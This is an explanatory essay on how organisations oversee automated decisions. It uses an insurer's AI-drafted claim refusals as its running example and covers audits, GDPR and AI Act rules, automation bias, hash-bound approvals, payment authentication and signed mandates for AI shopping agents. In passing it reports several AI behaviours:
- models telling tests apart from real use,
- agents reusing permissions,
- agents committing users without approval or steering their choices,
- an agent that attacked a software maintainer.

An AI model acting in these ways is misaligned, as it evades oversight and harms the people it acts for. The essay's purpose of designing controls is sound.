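Two American courts put the wrong version of an order on the public record. Bloomberg Law reports that an intern working for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT for research, which led to an order with quotations that didn't exist. A clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi used the AI tool Perplexity to draft an order that referred to parties and allegations unconnected with the case. Both judges told the Senate in letters that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including tools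 that check citations. These early drafts had skipped that review and should never have been made public.

According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), Wingate maintained that his mistakes were "clerical" and had not affected his reasoning. In October 2026 an appeals court disagreed, cancelled the injunction he had granted and ordered that a different judge take over the case.

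Both judges already had a sensible review, so a better one would not have helped. They needed a court filing system that would reject any document that didn't match the reviewed version. The insurer can take a simpler step now by finishing all rewriting before Dr. Marsh reads the letter and sending it back to her if anyone edits it later.

The same gap can open up over months, which is why the insurer has to retest the system after each of the vendor's updates.

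### What an audit inspects

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use some automated hiring tools must have had them independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

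This can reveal a bias that no single rejection would show. But the auditor doesn't check whether the tool was right to reject any particular candidate. If the insurer's 100 wrong refusals fell evenly across all groups, every ratio in an audit like this would be 1 and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that a person makes the real decision, and the public can't tell whether that is true.

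Enforcement was also weak. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller found that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools in roughly two years. An agency that waits for complaints will receive few, because rejected candidates rarely know that a tool was involved. The agency had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

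The White House accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 also relies on audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor of internal controls would normally inspect procedures and records, and might discover that a company skipped a safety test it had promised. The auditor would not see a refusal letter from an insurer that uses the company's model.

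The value of outside audits under Illinois's SB 315 likewise depends on what auditors are allowed to see. If they only compare a developer's conduct with its own safety plan, they can tell whether the developer broke the plan but not whether the plan was too weak. They could learn more by running their own tests and examining a random sample of real outputs and incidents.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so direct tests before release could miss a dangerous capability. Auditors therefore need records of what a system did after release as well as its test results.

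### When the law counts a review as real

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a company might hope to avoid it by having someone click "approve". To prevent this, the EU's data protection authorities require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK regulator says that Article 22 still applies if a person rubber-stamps the decision.

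The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

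The court's test covers more than scores that a human rubber-stamps, which is how *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?*, a blog post by artificialimpact, describes the ruling. The test is how strongly the final outcome depends on the score, so the ruling may still apply if an employee reads the file for 10 minutes but always follows the score. For an insurer in Europe, the ruling suggests that a system's recommendation could count as the decision, even if Dr. Marsh signs it.

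The post also proposes a quick test of oversight based on how often people overrule the system, and argues that people who do so 0.1% of the time aren't overseeing anything. That is a fair suspicion at the insurer, where a perfect reviewer would hold 5% of refusals. But an override rate, like the approval rates for coding agents, means little without an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong.

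The EU's AI Act regulates the overseer's job more closely. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

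Neither article requires a person to read each output before it takes effect, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a list of suspects. There, Article 14 forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed that match, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

Even the general protections may not apply to the insurer. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance, but does not clearly include AI that decides claims for a private insurer.

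### Ben Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws of this kind rest on a mostly false assumption, that a person who sees the output can correct it. He examined 41 policies on human oversight from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining the word precisely.

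Green first objects that people are bad at this kind of review. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from defendants' risk scores, but usually to detain people whose scores favored release, and more often if the defendant is Black. Explaining the system's reasoning doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong advice more.

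Green's second objection is that oversight can do harm. It gives officials a reason to adopt a system they would otherwise have to reject, and it shifts the blame to the system's operator. Detroit police, for example, arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the police should stop using a system that unreliable, and that no reviewer can make it acceptable.

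Green wants *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to publish a justification, including evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve it.

This objection has some force against the insurer. Dr. Marsh's signature makes it easier to defend a system that wrongly refuses 100 claims a month, and even careful readers would miss 40 of those errors. The automatic check on exclusions costs $50 for each error it prevents, and having people read the letters afterwards costs about $1,100 for each further error they catch. Both are worth paying for because each error causes $3,000 of harm, but the insurer should repair the system first and not use the readers as a reason to leave it unrepaired.

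Green's evidence is weaker for errors that a reader can catch by looking something up. Much of it concerns predictions that nobody in the courtroom can check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. He points out that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. But Dr. Marsh only has to open the policy to find out whether an exclusion exists. Deciding whether a patient needs physiotherapy is more like the cases Green describes, so she may well defer to the system or overrule it for bad reasons there.

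### How well reviewers do when they see the output

Doctors provide some of the best evidence, because researchers can test them on their own work and know the right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. They had limited time for half of the images.

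The experts were more accurate overall with the AI. However, in about 7% of cases, an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced and more self-assured experts relied less on the AI.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects when they had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

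| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The 7% in the pathology study measures something different, so the two results don't contradict each other.

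Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people who used AI to analyse data. Some found clear automation bias and others found little or none. Results differed even among studies of experts working in their own field with similar levels of automation. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that differences between the tasks explain much of this, but they say many studies describe their tasks too vaguely to tell.

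Experts doing familiar work probably show less automation bias, but the bias may not disappear. The 60% catch rate for the insurer's readers is therefore a guess until the insurer tests its own staff on its own letters.

Changing what reviewers see first may help. Green mentions evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The insurer could show Dr. Marsh the claim, the policy and the doctor's note, ask whether she would pay, and only then show her the letter. She has to read those documents anyway, so this adds little time. If she had already looked for an exclusion and found none, she would probably suspect a letter that cited one.

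### Faults that no single letter reveals

Supporters of policy reviews and audits can rightly reply that even an expert reading carefully can't see some faults in any one output. In Hilbert's example, the fault is the use of past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need.

Suppose the insurer's system is bad at reading handwriting. Of the 10,000 claims each month, 1,000 come with a handwritten doctor's note. The system refuses 240 of these (24%) and 1,760 of the other 9,000 (just under 20%). At the lower rate, it would refuse about 44 fewer of the claims with handwritten notes. If the two groups were equally likely to be refused, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 months.

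A reader who opens one of these letters sees that the note "does not support the claim". If her screen shows the system's typed transcription of the note, the letter looks correct. If it shows the original, she may catch the error and hold the letter, but she could easily treat the error as a one-off. An analyst who compares the two rates can find the pattern in an afternoon without reading any letters.

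The analyst's discovery is also worth more. If the handwriting fault causes all 44 extra refusals each month, careful readers would stop about 26 of them and would have to repeat that work every month. Repairing the fault would prevent all 44, or $132,000 of harm a month.

But the comparison can't show that the extra refusals are wrong, because doctors who write by hand might also leave out more of the information that the insurer needs. To find out whether there is a fault to repair, someone has to take a few dozen of these refusals and compare each letter with the original note.

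### Matching the review to the error

The insurer can now choose a review for each kind of error.

| Error | Review that suits it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself is unfair | Lawyers and doctors read the claims policy | Before the system uses the rule, and after any change |
| The system treats one group of claims worse | An analyst compares refusal rates, then someone reads letters from that group | Every month |
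| The letter cites an exclusion that isn't in the policy | Software compares every letter with the patient's policy | After the last edit |
| The letter misjudges what the patient needs | A doctor decides from the original documents, then reads the final letter | Before the letter goes out |
| The text or the patient's file changes after approval | Software looks for changes and returns the letter to the doctor | Just before posting |

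Sampling should accompany all of these to measure how many errors still get through. It is also the cheapest way to find kinds of error that nobody had thought to look for.

The reviews also need different people. Dr. Marsh is a good judge of whether a patient needs physiotherapy, but she shouldn't have to compare exclusion numbers all day when software can do it. The analyst may know nothing about medicine. Neither of them can change an unfair rule, so the head of claims has to see what they find.

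To check whether a review covered a decision, the insurer can take a letter that a patient received and find the exact file the reviewer had open, along with the time. If it can find only a list, a draft or last year's audit report, nobody reviewed that letter.

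## Tying an approval to one exact action

If the insurer compares a letter with the reviewed file only after a complaint, the patient already has the wrong letter. The insurer's software could make that comparison just before posting and hold back any letter that differs from the one Dr. Marsh approved. Her approval would then cover only that letter to that patient.

### The procedure

For the letter refusing Nadia's physiotherapy, it would work like this:

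1. The system finishes the letter, including any rewriting in plainer language, and locks the file.
2. Software calculates a fingerprint, or *hash*, of what Dr. Marsh is about to approve.
3. Her screen shows her that same content, next to the policy and the doctor's note.
4. If she approves, the software records her name, what she approved, how many times the system may do it and when the approval expires.
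5. She signs the record and the fingerprint together.
6. Just before posting, the mailing software calculates the fingerprint again, and posts the letter only if it matches.
7. The insurer keeps the letter, the signed record and the time of posting.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, and the same file always gives the same code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code. Changing one comma in Nadia's letter would give a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The mailing software therefore doesn't need to understand the letter to check that it matches the approved one.

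The fingerprint protects only what the insurer includes in it, so it should cover more than the letter.

| Part of the approval | What Dr. Marsh signs |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The letter, Nadia's address, the policy page it cites and the list of documents in her file |
| Name | Dr. Marsh |
| Scope | Refuse this one physiotherapy claim |
| Limit | Once |
| Expiry | 14 days after signing |

The fingerprint covers the list of documents, so if a doctor's note arrives late, the fingerprint changes and the letter goes back to her. The limit on reusing an approval matters more for payments, because without it a faulty system could pay the same bill twice on one approval.

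A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make, but anyone can check with the matching public key. If the AI system could use Dr. Marsh's key, her signature would prove nothing, so the key should be on a device that the system can't reach. The mailing software must also be the only way to send a refusal, since the claims system could otherwise skip the procedure by emailing patients directly.

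Step 3 is easy to get wrong. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to sign transfers from its main store of funds. The thieves had tampered with the web page where signers checked transfers, so it showed a routine payment while the signers' devices signed an instruction that gave the thieves control of the funds. The signatures were valid for that exact instruction, but the signers had never seen it in a form they could read.

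### Dynamic linking

European banks have tied approvals to exact payments on a large scale since 2019. EU law generally requires *strong customer authentication* for electronic payments, which means payers prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and a physical feature (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, such as those made online, the bank must also use *dynamic linking*, which ties the proof to one amount and one payee.

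Article 5 of the detailed rules, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, requires the bank to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the bank may not accept it if either changes. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lets the bank choose the technology, such as one-time passwords, digital signatures or another cryptographic method.

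OneSpan's *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way* describes a common method. Suppose Paul uses his laptop to order a €200 payment to his plumber. His phone receives a notification, and the banking app shows the amount and the plumber's name. He confirms with a fingerprint or face scan, the phone calculates a code from the amount and name, and the app sends the code to the bank.

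If malware on the laptop changes the order to €2,000 for a stranger before it reaches the bank, the app shows Paul the stranger's details and he can refuse. If an attacker changes the order after Paul confirms it, the code no longer matches the order. This is how dynamic linking defeats attackers who alter a payment in transit, as the payments company Tagada explains in its glossary. An ordinary one-time password would have worked for both the original payment and the altered one.

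When a company pays many people in one batch, the rules also require the code to be specific to the total amount and to all the payees. The EU's banking regulator, the European Banking Authority (EBA), has been asked how to do this when a file might contain thousands of account numbers, and told in a separate question that it was impractical to make a payer aware of every payee. Software can calculate one code for thousands of payments, but the person approving them can't read them all. Dr. Marsh could likewise sign one fingerprint covering all 2,000 refusals without reading any of them.

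### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank puts fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about €2 in every €100,000 paid. The effect of strong authentication seems to depend on the type of payment.

| Payments | Fraud rate by value without strong authentication, compared with the rate with it |
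|---|---|
| Cards, within the area | Twice as high |
| Cards, payments to businesses whose payment firm is outside the area | Three times as high |
| Credit transfers from one account to another | Generally lower |

The card figures favour strong authentication. According to the EBA and ECB, the figures for credit transfers don't show that it is less effective, since banks use it mainly for larger or riskier transfers, which attract more fraud. They exempt transfers that fraudsters are less likely to target, such as those between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems.

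Authentication may not explain the whole gap, because the groups of card payments also differ in other ways. Banks also introduced dynamic linking and the identity check together for most online payments, so the fraud rates don't show how much linking an approval to an exact amount and payee adds on its own.

One exemption resembles "don't ask again". A payer can use strong authentication once to put someone on a list of *trusted beneficiaries*, and later payments to that person may not need a new code. These payments had a higher fraud rate than the average for all credit transfers, but for online card payments in 2024 the rate was below the card average, so standing permission doesn't always go with more fraud. A bank that uses one of these exemptions becomes liable for unauthorised payments, which gives it a reason to choose carefully.

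### When payers approve the wrong payment

Tying an approval to one exact payment gives little protection to a payer who has been deceived. Suppose a criminal phones Paul, pretends to be from his bank and persuades him to move €2,000 to a "safe" account. Paul's app shows the correct amount and the account he means to pay. He approves the payment, the code matches those details, and the money goes to the criminal.

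Fraud of this kind is now more common in credit transfers than altered or stolen payment orders. The EBA and ECB report that manipulation of the payer rose from 65% of the value of fraudulent transfers in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Fraudulent transfers totalled €2.5 billion in 2024, so deceived payers sent roughly €1.85 billion themselves. The EBA (2025) said that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to prevent, but that manipulation needs new measures.

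The shift may be partly a sign of success, since a criminal who can't alter a payment has to persuade someone to make it. But total fraud is still rising. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports that fraudulent payments in the euro area reached €1.9 billion in the second half of 2025, 8% more than a year earlier, and that credit transfer fraud rose about 15%.

Since October 2025, banks have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer authorises a transfer. The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud* describes this check as highly effective against honest mistakes but less so against sophisticated fraud, because criminals can use accounts that pass it.

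An exact approval can count against a fraud victim, because the bank can show that he approved that exact payment. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. Britain, by contrast, now requires payment firms to reimburse most victims. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation will give consumers a right to a refund, under certain conditions, if a criminal impersonated their bank (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect that banks will have to comply in the first half of 2028.

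### Mandates for AI shopping agents

Paul chose the payee and the amount himself. When an AI agent does the shopping, the shop and the bank also need to know whether the buyer wanted this purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses this with *mandates*, signed records of what an agent may buy and pay for. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 companies supported its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal.

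The original version of AP2 had an intent mandate for the buyer's instructions, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reduces these to a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Either can be *closed*, covering one finished purchase, or *open*, setting limits on a purchase the agent hasn't found yet.

| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
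|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The agent may buy this basket | The agent may pay for this basket |
| Who checks it | The shop | The company that supplies the payment details, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| What the closed version contains | The hash of the basket that the shop signed | The same hash, linking the payment to that basket |
| What the open version contains | Limits on the purchase and the agent's public key | Limits on the payment and the agent's public key |

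Proskauer's customer wants two boxes of dog food. If she is present for the purchase, her agent fills a basket and the shop signs a record of its contents. The agent then sends the mandates to a *trusted surface*, a screen whose software must not rely on a language model. If the basket holds 101 two-packs, she sees that on the screen and can refuse the order. If she signs, the shop and the payment companies check the mandates before completing the purchase, and return signed receipts. AP2 requires ordinary, predictable code for these checks because it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

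A buyer who is absent when her agent makes a purchase can't see the basket. *Agents of Commerce* gives the example of a buyer who wants an agent to buy a particular model of running shoe as soon as it goes on sale. The agent asks her for a top price, a size and a colour. In the current version, she signs those limits as open mandates, preferably with a short expiry. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check that the purchase is within her limits.

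With a $100 limit, the £250 shoes in Proskauer's other example would fail this check. But the buyer still hasn't approved a particular pair. If she forgot to set a size, shoes in the wrong size would pass.

An agent might also use the same open mandates twice. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting more open mandates until it receives a rejection of the previous ones, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 is otherwise designed to treat the agent as untrusted. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes later work by Lan and colleagues that adds a check to AP2 so that each mandate works only once, even when several requests arrive together.

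*Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that limits both single transactions and totals, for people and organisations as well as agents. Suppose an agent may spend $100 in total and sends two $80 orders at the same moment. Each is within the limit, so both could go through if the shops checked before either had recorded a sale. The protocol would reserve $80 of the limit before issuing a credential that works for only one purchase. The other order would then fail because only $20 was left.

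### Delegation beyond shopping

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed permissions for agents that do other kinds of work. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person allow one online service to use information held by another, for example to let a calendar app read an airline booking.

Under their proposal, the user signs a *delegation token* for the agent. It refers to two other tokens that identify the user and the agent. It can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires, how a service can check whether the user has revoked it, and where to record the agent's actions. A service verifies all three tokens before giving the agent access. Such tokens could have identified who was running the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, if the sites the agent used had required them.

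A delegation token usually permits many actions, so its limits matter. South and colleagues recommend mainly restricting which files and tools an agent can use, because ordinary software can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only. The limits of a task such as "draft a financial report" are much harder to enforce. Users can still set limits in plain language. In one example, a user lets an agent work on folders about "projectAlpha" but not on the financial ones. A language model turns this instruction into precise rules, which the user reviews before they take effect.

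South and colleagues admit that people reviewing the rules may miss subtle errors, especially when there are many rules. An attacker might also trick the language model into writing rules that are too generous. And if the agent uses an outside service, that service may have to enforce the limits.

Later work deals with what happens after the user grants a permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review of this research, describes credentials that one agent can pass to another without expanding what they permit. It also describes Bounded Agents, a system that records each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. That record could help in the example from Hossain and colleagues, where sending a file to an approved auditor looks harmless unless it is considered together with the earlier steps.

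The *API Liability Framework*, an anonymous policy proposal, sets a weaker requirement. Every automated action would have to be traceable to a specific person who is legally responsible for it, but nobody would have to approve the action beforehand. The insurer could comply by naming its head of claims as the person responsible for all 2,000 refusals and sending them out as before.

### The insurer's new process

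The insurer should first require exact approval for the refusals that would do the most harm if wrong. Suppose it ranks refusals by how much the patient would lose from an error, and the top 300 account for 60% of the harm, or $180,000 a month. A doctor spends 20 minutes on each one, deciding the claim from the policy and the patient's records, then reading and signing the finished letter.

| | Reading all 2,000 refusals | Exact approval of the costliest 300 |
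|---|---|---|
| Time per letter | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Hours a month | 333 | 100 |
| Monthly cost | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| Harm prevented, catching 60% of errors | $180,000 | $108,000 |
| Harm prevented per dollar | $4.50 | $9 |
| Share of harm the insurer must pay for before it gains | about 22% | about 11% |

Dr. Marsh has 40 hours a month for this work, enough for 120 letters. Two other doctors can take 90 each, for a total of 300. Each letter has one owner. If Nadia's claim is among the 300, Dr. Marsh signs the refusal, and Nadia gets ten days to object before it takes effect. Her objection would become part of the file and change the fingerprint, so the refusal couldn't take effect until Dr. Marsh had looked at the file again.

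The fingerprint also stops letters that change after approval, which careful reading alone can't do. Once the insurer has connected its systems, comparing fingerprints costs almost nothing per letter.

The lower threshold doesn't help if the insurer pays for only 2% of the harm. Exact approval would then save the insurer $2,160 a month and cost $12,000, so the insurer would still need pressure from a regulator or a duty to pay patients automatically. The threshold again leaves out the money the insurer keeps by refusing valid claims. It also depends on ranking the refusals well, and would go back up to 22% if the chosen 300 accounted for only 30% of the harm.

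### The other 1,700 refusals

Exact approval of the 300 most expensive refusals does not reduce the harm from the other 1,700, which comes to $120,000 a month. A patient may also be unable to afford a treatment that looks cheap to the insurer.

The insurer should therefore run its automatic check of cited exclusions on all 2,000 letters. If the check prevents 40% of the harm in each group, the 1,700 letters that the doctors don't read cause $72,000 of harm instead of $120,000. Because the check leaves fewer errors for the doctors to catch, they now prevent $64,800 of harm, and the threshold for their work rises to about 19%. The threshold would be 37% if they read every letter after the check. The check and the doctors together cost $14,000 a month and reduce the total harm from $300,000 to $115,200.

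The head of claims can then sign a limited standing permission for the 1,700, much like an open mandate. It would let the mailing software send a refusal only if

- the claim is below a stated cost,
- the letter's fingerprint matches the version that passed the automatic check,
- the system has sent no more than 1,700 such refusals that month, and
- the permission hasn't expired, which happens at the end of the month or when the vendor changes the model.

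The limit would stop a fault that suddenly produced 3,000 refusals. But nobody has approved the individual letters, so the insurer shouldn't tell patients that a doctor has. These patients should also get ten days to object, and if they do, the letter should go to a person. The insurer can read a random sample to check whether its ranking has put serious cases in the wrong group.

Reading all 1,700 letters after the check would cost $34,000 and prevent another $43,200 of harm. The total benefit still exceeds the cost, but the insurer would gain only if it had to pay for more than about 79% of that harm. A regulator that wants someone to read these letters will probably have to require it.

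### The limits of exact approval

A person can approve an exact action only once it is fully specified, but people often use agents because they don't want to specify every action. *The Interposition Problem*, a Futurium forum post by Stefano Valente, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "handle my inbox for the week". The agent might sort messages harmlessly and then commit the user to a meeting or a financial arrangement in a reply the user never approved.

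The agent could sort and draft under a general permission and ask the user before sending any reply that makes a commitment. But someone has to decide which replies make one. "Thursday should be fine" might be small talk or acceptance of a contract, and if the agent makes that judgment, it also decides when the user is asked. Valente also warns that an agent can present a choice in a way that makes refusal difficult, so the user formally approves what the agent has effectively decided.

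Exact approval also takes time, so the fingerprint should cover everything that could change the decision, but only that. If it includes Nadia's phone number, a new number would send the refusal back to Dr. Marsh needlessly. Suppose 30 of the 300 letters return this way and each needs five more minutes. That costs only $300 a month, but after enough pointless returns Dr. Marsh may go back to signing letters without looking.

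Most importantly, a matching fingerprint doesn't prove that anyone understood the letter. Dr. Marsh could sign 120 letters in ten minutes and every fingerprint would match. The insurer can record how long each letter was open, but she might have been at lunch for part of that time. It still needs to plant wrong letters among the real ones to see whether she catches them.

The doctors miss 40% of the errors even when they read carefully, so some wrong refusals will go out with a valid signature for that exact letter. If one of those patients appeals, a different doctor should start again from the policy and the patient's records, without treating the signature as evidence that the refusal was right.
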